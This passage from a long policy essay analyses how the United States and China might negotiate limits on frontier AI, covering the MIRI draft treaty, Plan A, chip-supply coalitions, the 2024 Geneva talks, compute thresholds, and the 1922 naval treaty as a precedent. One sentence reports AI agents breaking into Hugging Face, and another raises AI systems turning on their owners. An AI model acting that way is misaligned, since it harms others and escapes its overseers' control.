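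Countries outside the agreement could cause problems even without a superintelligence project of their own. In an essay defending the draft, MIRI notes that a member government could secretly move its research to a non-member country and that researchers could emigrate. Companies outside the agreement would have no compliance costs and could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining. The draft would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, which would address some of these problems. To attract new members, the founders would offer access to their computing clusters and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions.

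As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The rule covers projects in member countries too. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Each would therefore give its main rival advance permission to strike its data centers, with little protection against misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that states will take such action anyway if they feel threatened, and that written conditions should make abuse less likely.

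Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept it as a signatory. The draft borrows a solution from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

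The draft also describes six stages by which the two countries might get there. Scher and colleagues call the sequence hypothetical and do not recommend it. The first stage is a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. In the second, officials would set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are computing. The limits would not take effect until the fourth stage, when many other countries would also join. The last two stages cover the research needed to build superintelligence safely, and its eventual use.

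The 2026 talks have produced statements about human control and a planned incident channel, which are parts of the first two stages. The stages have no dates, which is a weakness because the draft assumes that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the two countries took three years to reach the fourth stage, a developer could achieve the same capability with one twenty-seventh of the operations it needs now. A compute threshold that looked safe at the start would then be far too high.

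### A club that controls the chips

Another approach starts with the countries that supply the hardware. MIRI points out that Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory market. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply to nearly everyone else. Each of them could also block the plan, because the controls would fail if the only supplier of an essential part kept selling.

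One such club is Pax Silica, which the United States launched to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy rather than to limit AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* names Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain as the six countries that first came together under American leadership. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Pax Silica later had 24 signatories, including the European Union, which joined in June 2026 after France dropped its opposition. Members got more secure supplies and did not have to restrict their AI companies, so this growth is weak evidence that a club with limits would expand as fast.

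China is the obvious outsider. It could undermine the club slowly by building its own chips, or quickly by withholding minerals. It has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes as its answer to Pax Silica. Two rival clubs would compete for members, so each would be reluctant to impose burdensome rules.

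Middle powers have advanced economies but no frontier developer to match the American or Chinese ones. Several writers have suggested that these countries should use the supply chain to advance their own interests. Chatham House suggests that such a country should make itself indispensable in one segment of the chain. Forethought, a research group, imagines a deal in which allies keep supplying chips to the United States in return for access to its best models. The allies would hold kill switches that could destroy American data centers, in case Washington broke the deal once it no longer needed the chips.

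Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, favors a coalition of democracies. Europe would contribute money and industry, Japan and South Korea their positions in the chip trade, and Canada and Britain technical talent. Leicht considers internal strife a large risk, however. Countries can also lose supply leverage by using it. Bennett School (2026) notes that after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

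These proposals are mainly about keeping influence or access, but middle powers could use the same leverage to demand limits from both superpowers. Washington and Beijing would then have strong reason to press the coalition's members one at a time, and most members depend on at least one of the two for trade or defense. The coalition would need to agree beforehand on how to compensate a member that came under pressure.

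### A universal forum

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that these bodies probably could not constrain anyone, because the UN cannot override its members on technology and lacks the speed and technical knowledge to keep up. The panel might still help negotiators, because governments may trust an assessment of the dangers by scientists from many countries more than one by a rival.

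A universal agreement would leave few outsiders, but under consensus rules any member could block it, and the most powerful countries can stay away. Some broad groups, such as the G20, also cannot compel their members. On 1 September 2026, before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would ask the group not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Canada, by contrast, was expected to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that Washington objected to any institution that might write rules and offered none of its own. The US request still leaves room for a bilateral deal.

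China has reasons beyond safety for preferring the UN. According to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, some analysts think a two-country arrangement would make it harder for Beijing to present itself as the representative of developing countries. A UN process is also slow, so it would probably leave Chinese companies unrestricted for years. China has nevertheless joined the bilateral talks, so it clearly does not require negotiations to go through the UN.

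A small group can also write the rules and then invite others. Negotiators drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a UN committee of eighteen countries, and 191 states eventually became parties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, North Korea left, and all four built nuclear weapons. The treaty survived because a few more nuclear arsenals did not make everyone else's restraint pointless. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would make restraint pointless, so their draft treats outsiders harshly. A government more worried about hackers or losing its technological advantage could accept more countries staying out and start with fewer members.

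### What went wrong in Geneva

The Geneva talks of May 2024 had only two parties but produced no agreement, mainly because each side wanted to discuss something different. Beforehand, an American official said the talks would concern risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would not aim at particular results, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Americans also planned to complain about China's use of AI in its military and security services. But they would not negotiate over their technology protection policies, South China Morning Post (2024) reported, although these policies were China's main complaint about the United States.

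Chinese officials had a new reason to raise that complaint. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was making preliminary plans to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI models as well as to chips. The Global Times cited that report in its account of the meeting.

The official American and Chinese statements agree on the outline of the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive and said the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegates had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

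The claim that the talks failed comes mostly from Americans. It rests partly on four unnamed attendees who told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had brushed aside their concerns about runaway AI. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and now writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a similar account under his own name. He says Washington sent technical experts to explain the gravest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

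The contrast between experts and diplomats is probably overstated. Both governments' statements list Chinese officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. Neither statement names these officials or describes their training, so they may have had little technical knowledge or said little. Geopolitechs makes a milder claim, reporting that Americans privately complained that the Chinese delegation leaned toward diplomats and general policy officials. The heads of the American delegation were also policy officials, from the White House and the State Department.

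Chinese accounts describe the same exchange as a success, or at least a reasonable beginning. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, presented the meeting as a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told the Global Times that the delegates had raised export restrictions because the United States was using AI as a weapon against China's development. These accounts treat export restrictions as a proper subject for talks on AI and do not deny that the delegation pressed the issue.

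The two countries also meant different things by AI safety. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in unofficial exchanges between experts, reports that the Chinese participants mostly had existing problems in mind, such as chip restrictions, content rules and model registration, while the Americans talked about catastrophes and loss of control. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion at all. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, suspects that Chinese officials are more concerned about advanced AI than they claim. The newspaper also notes a pattern in earlier talks of China saying it was behind and then winning concessions.

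The two sides could have settled some of the agenda before they met, for example by giving export controls a separate session. China did more than the United States to define the agenda publicly before the New York talks of September 2026. In an online post, China Central Television asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and said Washington must first show that any rules applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress treats the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions.

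### Trading chips for safety

China wants chips and the United States wants safety commitments, so an exchange seems natural. Suppose a safety commitment by China would benefit the United States by 5 points and harm China by 3, while looser US chip controls would benefit China by 6 and harm the United States by 4. Neither government would make its concession alone. If they trade concessions, the United States gains a net 1 point and China gains 3.

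The exchange would also address a Chinese objection. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts find it hard to believe that American safety proposals are about mutual security while Washington keeps tightening its restrictions. Loosening the controls would be evidence of good faith, because Washington would be giving up something it values.

But chips are an unusual thing to offer, because they speed up the development that the commitment is supposed to make safer. If supplying them therefore lost the United States 6 points instead of 4, the exchange would leave it a point worse off overall. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal. McGuire adds that the United States would have to hope that China kept its promise and did not use its new capabilities against American interests. McGuire also notes that the Americans and Soviets never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

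Timing makes the problem worse, because China could keep the chips after breaking its promise. The United States could deliver them in installments, each after China completed a step that inspectors could check, or it could rent out computing power in foreign data centers and end the contracts after a breach. Because Washington could cut off access, renting would be safer for it but worth less to Beijing. The November 2026 rule, however, restricted such rentals. The draft by Scher and colleagues reduces the danger in another way, by giving countries chips for joining but letting them use large clusters only in monitored facilities.

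Linkage can also prevent an agreement that would otherwise succeed. The two governments might have an 80% chance of agreeing on an incident channel and, independently, a 30% chance of agreeing on chips. If each agreement depends on the other, the chance of getting the channel falls to 24%. Soviet leaders removed such a condition in 1987 when they separated a missile treaty from the issue of missile defense.

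In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI without export controls on the agenda, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Within the week the presidents approved a channel and a dialogue, neither of which the Geneva meeting had produced. The narrower agenda may have helped, but so may two earlier events. The governments had seen Mythos, and in July hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is hard to tell how much each mattered.

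The separation is also incomplete, because the AI dialogue is part of the mechanism for trade talks. Rediff reported that Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Beijing could still apply pressure of its own, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, had warned after Geneva that negotiators could never fully isolate AI from the rest of the relationship.

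Removing only chips from the agenda also favors the United States, which could still raise its own commercial complaint about distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Center for American Progress recommends that both sides set their complaints aside while they discuss loss of control. That arrangement seems more likely to last.

### Small steps or a comprehensive bargain

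American commentators disagree about what the talks should lead to. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, supports talking but opposes signing anything enforceable. The other three authors in the table were introduced earlier.

| | What to discuss first | Chip controls | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations) | Safety only, in a narrow dialogue | Tighten them and keep them out of the talks | Possible once the American lead is much larger |
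| Singer (Carnegie) | How to test models for extreme risks | Do not trade them for safety | No grand bargain |
| R Street Institute | Shared concerns and crisis channels | Not discussed | None that anyone could enforce |
| Center for American Progress | An emergency line and a definition of a genuine threat | Set the dispute aside | Explore ways to slow development together |

All four would begin with something small, so they disagree mostly about what should come next. The Center for American Progress wanted five results from the September talks: an emergency line, a definition of the threats that would justify slowing development, a working group on slowing it, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control. The governments agreed on a version of the emergency line and planned another meeting. They announced no definition, no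 promise about research and no discussion of slowing down.

People on both sides of this debate cite the events of 1963. In June of that year the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement, which created a direct communications link between their capitals but placed no restrictions on either country. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This ended a practice that all three countries had considered important.

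The three governments that signed the test ban had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958, but could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. They left out underground tests and banned the rest, which they could check from a distance. For AI, this suggests starting with something each country can already observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centers, although satellites cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

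It is less clear that the hotline led to the treaty, because they came less than two months apart, which is too short for the hotline to have built the trust the treaty needed. The limited ban did not soon lead to a full one either. The Americans and Soviets kept testing underground for decades, and negotiators did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, which has still not entered into force. France and China stayed outside the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The 1963 treaty survived their tests because neither country was close to overtaking the superpowers.

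Small steps can also fail to do what they are meant to do. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up an AI alert system without trusting each other, as long as both acknowledged that they are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani of RSIS agreed that such a system was achievable but expected it to do little to reduce competition.

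The R Street Institute worries that talks that begin with communication channels may drift into limits that only one side keeps. It cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty system in the 1930s after other navies had planned around the treaty's limits on battleships, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons. Both examples are serious, but they support a narrower conclusion than the institute draws, because Japan left openly and with notice, and the weapons convention had no inspectors. A negotiator could respond by asking for better terms on exit and verification, though verification will be harder for software than for battleships.

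A grand bargain would let the United States and China trade concessions across many issues, whereas settling the easy issues first uses up concessions they might have traded for agreement on the hard ones. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings said a grand bargain was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The record of 2026 supports his view, since neither government has proposed a limit that such a bargain could include.

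### Does a limit need a crisis?

McGuire notes that the 1963 agreements came within about nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire's claim that American-Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing substantive before the crisis is slightly too strong, because the nuclear powers had informally stopped testing from 1958 to 1961. But the crisis clearly mattered, and McGuire argues that Chinese leaders never had a similar experience that might have made them take arms control seriously.

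Wilkinson and colleagues argue more broadly that rapid progress on global AI governance may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. They argue that the United States currently has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of its models. A crisis could weaken such objections. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks.

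Their other cases are less encouraging. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led to stronger national agencies and somewhat clearer norms. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the governance crises often produce is not reliably good.

Governments have also reached agreements without a sudden disaster. The great powers limited their battleships in 1922 to contain an expensive arms race. Governments later banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for stopping a technology in advance. The laser ban required little sacrifice from its members, but the naval limits required a substantial one. A crisis therefore seems to make demanding limits more likely, but isn't strictly necessary.

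The events of 2026 provide a small test of the crisis argument. Mythos and the July break-in alarmed both governments, which responded with a dialogue and a channel but did not agree to any limit. China's foreign ministry dismissed American developers' calls to slow down as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times. Supporters of the argument can reply that the shocks were too small. They may be right, but this makes the argument hard to disprove, because they could say the same of any crisis that fails to produce a limit.

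A crisis would also have to affect both sides in the right way. In the waiting-period example, if an accident lowered both countries' no-deal outcomes from 0 to −6, they would both accept any wait under nine months, instead of only waits between two and six months. If the accident alarmed only A, the range of acceptable waits would still grow, but A would lose leverage. And if each government blamed the other, they could retaliate instead of negotiating.

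Waiting is also risky. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, and they would have more chips to find. McGuire likewise objects that waiting means betting on a disaster severe enough to change Beijing's mind.

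Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting either. They found that governments handled crises better when they already had institutions and technical expertise, so they want officials to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, and build informal lines of communication. The incident channel would help in a crisis even if it never led to a limit. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. In December 2026, the two governments had still not said who would answer a call on the channel.

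## Setting the opening demand

Neither government has proposed a limit on frontier AI, so the best examples of possible opening demands come from researchers. Anyone drafting a demand has to decide what to limit, at what level, for which countries and for how long, and whether to set the same limit for both sides or let the leader stay ahead.

How far to push on each point depends on what the other side could accept. In the waiting-period example, countries A and B both gain from any wait between two and six months. A wants a short wait and might open at two and a half months, while B might open at five and a half. Either opening would leave both countries better off than no deal. If A opened at one month, B would lose by accepting and might conclude that A did not want an agreement. But A does not know exactly how short a wait B would accept, so a modest opening may give B a longer wait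 than it would have insisted on.

### What to limit

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, limits training, chips and research. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the facility, and could use only methods on an approved list. Owners of chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. The chip limit is consistent with the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

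The ban on research is the most unusual of these demands. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on training alone would fail as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

Plan A would let companies keep training new models in monitored data centers, but only up to a capability ceiling. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose writer contributed to the scenario, explains that the United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Capability is closer to what governments worry about than the number of operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a capability ceiling, but they object that nobody can confidently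 predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer might discover only after the run that it had broken the rule.

Plan A would also make companies publish their research methods. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that researchers might then publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic called for criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another commenter replied that if only the two governments had the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Publication would also affect the balance between the two countries, because American companies are ahead and presumably have more secrets to give away.

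Negotiators could also ask for less. Kokotajlo suggested in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that governments could make AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This rule looks equal but preserves the American lead in hardware, because 20% of the larger American stock of computing power is still much more than 20% of a rival's.

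In the least demanding proposal, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group calls for a global compact confined to the most severe risks. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the group would define the most powerful systems by their training compute, roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, and by capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. Developers would test such systems for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control) and report serious incidents, but they could still train models of any size.

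This proposal would require little of anyone, which is its main attraction as an opening demand. South Korea's rules already use about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same figure, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposes something comparable. But agreeing on which models deserve scrutiny falls far short of agreeing to stop building them, and a negotiator who opened with the band would find it hard to ask for a ban later in the same talks.

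### Which models each threshold would catch

The proposals differ by a factor of up to a thousand in the number of operations at which their main rule applies.

| Training operations | What would happen above this level | Models already above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | Nearly every well-known language model since GPT-3 in 2020 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 50 to 100 by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
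| 10²⁶ | Testing and reporting, lower end of the band (Strategic Foresight Group) | Grok 3, Grok 4, possibly Claude Opus 4, and probably several later American models |
| 10²⁷ | Testing and reporting, upper end of the band (Strategic Foresight Group) | None that a developer has confirmed |

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using the models in the table, but no company could train another one like them with more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft sets this limit slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

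The higher rows are less certain because developers rarely publish these figures. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations as of about mid-2025, but it inferred some of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were estimated to be above 10²⁶. By July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. An unofficial estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷, just above the band. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule written for a few exceptional systems could soon cover much of the industry.

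The compute level at which a ban is set also determines who gives something up. Four of the 33 models in Epoch AI's count were Chinese, and the largest of them was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. In mid-2025, a ban at 10²⁶ would have stopped xAI from training another model with as much compute as Grok 3, while letting Chinese developers use almost three times the compute of any model they were known to have. A ban at 10²⁴ would have stopped the leading companies in both countries from training models as large as their largest existing ones.

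A threshold set in operations is a crude measure of capability from the start, and it loosens as methods improve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Such a limit constrains a country least if it has good methods and few chips, which is roughly how Chinese developers describe themselves.

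### Equal limits and the American lead

Suppose China is eight months behind the United States and both countries accept a ceiling at the current American level. For the first eight months the ceiling restrains only American companies, and after that the two countries are level. Negotiators could instead freeze each country where it is, which would preserve the gap while the agreement lasted. They could also let China close part of the gap, such as half.

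A common ceiling would be hard to defend in Washington. The Trump administration's plan for AI, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Anthropic's chief executive wants a slower pace, but the company has published an essay on how the United States can stay ahead through 2028. In it, the company credits export controls with holding China back. A president who signed a common ceiling would have to explain why those controls had been worthwhile if China was going to catch up anyway.

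A treaty that froze the existing lead would be at least as hard for Beijing to accept. Chinese officials already describe export controls as suppression, and such a treaty would oblige China to accept the disadvantage they cause. Before the New York talks, Chinese state television asked that any rules apply equally to American companies.

The MIRI draft is open to both complaints. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft gives up the American technological lead, since American companies could no longer extend it. But those companies could keep using the large models they had already trained, and no Chinese company could train a model to match them. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for access to those models, or for time to train comparable ones before the ban began.

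Plan A openly accepts a tie. One of its principles is to let other companies and countries catch up, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, should appeal to China as the trailing side. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the leading power would be restraining itself to get a deal, as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thinks AI is more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are, because a country's own AI systems might turn on it or help a leader seize power. On this view, the United States would gain from restraint even if China caught up. An American official who thinks these dangers are remote has no reason to accept the argument. Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at only 5% to 20%.

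Each kind of limit may fail on its own. For example, suppose a limit would give the United States 5 points of extra safety and China 2. Without a deal, the United States expects to keep its lead, which it values at 8, and China expects to catch up, which it values at 6.

With a common ceiling, the United States gains 5 points and loses 8, so it is 3 points worse off, while China gains 2. China's gain is too small to compensate the United States. With a frozen lead, the United States gains 5 points, while China gains 2 and loses 6, so China is 4 points worse off. The United States could compensate China by giving up something else that both sides value at 4.5 points, which would leave each half a point better off. If the United States valued its lead at only 4 points, however, it would accept the common ceiling without compensation.

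An agreement could also make the two countries equal by one measure and unequal by another. For instance, it might set the same capability ceiling for both but let the United States keep more chips, so that its companies could run many more copies of equally capable models. Each government could then emphasize the term that suited it.

Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That may be true at the frontier, where Chinese companies would have less new work to copy. But a company that is eight months behind can still copy everything the leader did in those eight months, so China might still catch up with the United States even if it would not overtake it.

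The balance of power could also shift after the agreement is signed. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives neither country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The objection is stronger against an agreement that freezes one country's lead, because the country that accepted less has an obvious reason to reopen the terms once it is stronger.

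### How long the limit should last

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years. They make their deal in 2029 and stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They move on to superintelligence in 2040, but the pause could continue if researchers had not solved the safety problems by then.

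Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to plan on a much longer agreement. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, and the last of the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project assumes that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually allow dangerous training on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

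An agreement's length also affects the bargaining. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), argued that a longer-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. It is easier to enforce because a government that cheats for a quick gain stands to lose more future cooperation. It is harder to reach because a slightly better share is worth more when the terms will last, so each side has more reason to hold out for one. Fearon modeled the talks as a war of attrition, in which each side endures the harm from delay in the hope that the other will give in.

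To apply this to AI, suppose racing is worth 2 points a year to each of two countries. They can choose between two versions of a pause. One is worth 6 points a year to country A and 4 to country B, and the other is worth 4 to A and 6 to B. A country that cheats gets 9 points that year, but the pause then collapses and both countries race again. Each year there is also a fixed chance that an outside event, such as a breakthrough in a third country, makes a pause useless, whether or not the two have signed one. The expected length is the average number of years until such an event. The table shows the position of the country offered the worse terms.

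| Expected length | Value of keeping the pause | Value of cheating in the first year | When holding out for a year pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 11 | Never |
| 4 years | 16 | 15 | If the chance of getting the better terms is above 33% |
| 10 years | 40 | 27 | If the chance of getting the better terms is above 11% |

The two-year pause would be quick to negotiate, but the country with the worse terms would cheat. That country would comply with the ten-year pause, but it would hold off on agreeing if waiting a year gave it even a one-in-eight chance of getting the better terms. When both countries reason like this, the talks can drag on while the race continues. The four-year pause is just long enough to make complying worthwhile for the country with the worse terms, and holding out for better terms is less tempting than with the ten-year pause.

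Inspections could change this trade-off. If they cut the payoff for cheating from 9 to 5, the value of cheating on the two-year pause would fall to 7, and the country would keep to the pause. Fear of the race would discourage holding out. If racing were worth nothing instead of 2, a country facing a ten-year pause would hold out only if its chance of better terms was above 22%.

The example probably makes short pauses look too easy to negotiate. It assumes that the terms stop mattering when the pause ends, but the country ahead on the last day could carry its advantage into the next race. A government that expected superintelligence soon after a two-year pause might bargain as hard over the terms as it would over permanent ones. A known end date also encourages cheating in the last few months, when there is little cooperation left to lose.

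### The Washington Naval Conference

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, made one of the most successful sweeping offers in the history of arms control on 12 November 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships, and Hughes had invited them and six other countries to Washington. Most delegates expected a welcoming speech, but Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and read out what each of the three navies should scrap.

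The United States would give up 30 ships, Britain 19 and Japan 17, including ships still under construction. Britain would also cancel four ships it had not begun. All these ships came to almost 1.9 million tons. The three navies would eventually replace their remaining ships up to limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Hughes's offer was believable because he began with the American ships, some of which the government had already spent large sums on. The United States gave up less than it seemed to, however, because Congress was reluctant to pay for finishing them. Britain had heavy war debts, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. All three governments knew they would be badly off without a deal.

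The argument was mostly about the ratio. Hughes had based it on existing strength, counting unfinished ships as well as finished ones. Japanese naval experts objected to this method and wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Negotiators of AI limits would have a similar dispute about whether to count models that companies have trained but not released, or chips they have ordered but not installed.

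Hughes knew how far Japan would retreat because an American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was secretly reading its delegates' cables. In late November, Tokyo told the delegates to fall back to 65% if necessary, and then to 60% if the other powers agreed not to strengthen their Pacific bases. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60% with little fear that Japan would walk away, and Japan accepted it in mid-December. But Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, believed that his country could not afford a war with the United States, so Japan might have accepted 60% anyway.

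The treaty that the powers signed on 6 February 1922 compensated Japan for accepting a smaller navy by barring new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including at the American bases in the Philippines and Guam. Japan's navy would therefore still be the strongest one near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had proposed scrapping, and in exchange the Americans finished two more ships and the British built two. The limits rose slightly, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, while France and Italy accepted 175,000 each.

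These terms are very close to the opening offer. Hughes asked for enormous cuts but kept the ranking of the navies the same, except that Britain accepted equality with the United States. He asked for roughly what he wanted instead of inflating his demand to leave room for concessions. The other delegations also had reason to think his sweeping offer was sincere, because it specified what the United States would destroy and they could see that he would benefit if they accepted.

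Hughes had less success with smaller ships. He had proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France would not accept the submarine limits, and the treaty set no totals for any of the three. The navies then competed in cruisers. An AI agreement that restricted only large training runs could similarly lead companies to put more effort into algorithms or into getting more from the models they already had.

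The conference fits only half of Fearon's argument. The treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, long enough to make the ratio worth bargaining hard over, but the negotiators needed only twelve weeks. The expense of the naval race probably explains much of this speed, since each month of delay meant more spending on ships. Japan also had little prospect of better terms, because the United States could outbuild it if the talks failed.

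An American president could imitate Hughes by opening with a list of data centers to shut down or training runs to cancel, if the companies that owned them could be persuaded to agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues cites the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, but its own opening demand has no such list. The comparison has limits. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each navy could count the others' ships and had a long time to respond. A company can copy a model in hours and keep the copy after deleting the original in front of inspectors.

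Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start, and their faction gained influence in the early 1930s. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies. When the United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. If a Chinese government accepted a frozen American lead while it was short of chips, it might well demand equal limits once it had enough chips of its own.

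## Offers meant to be refused

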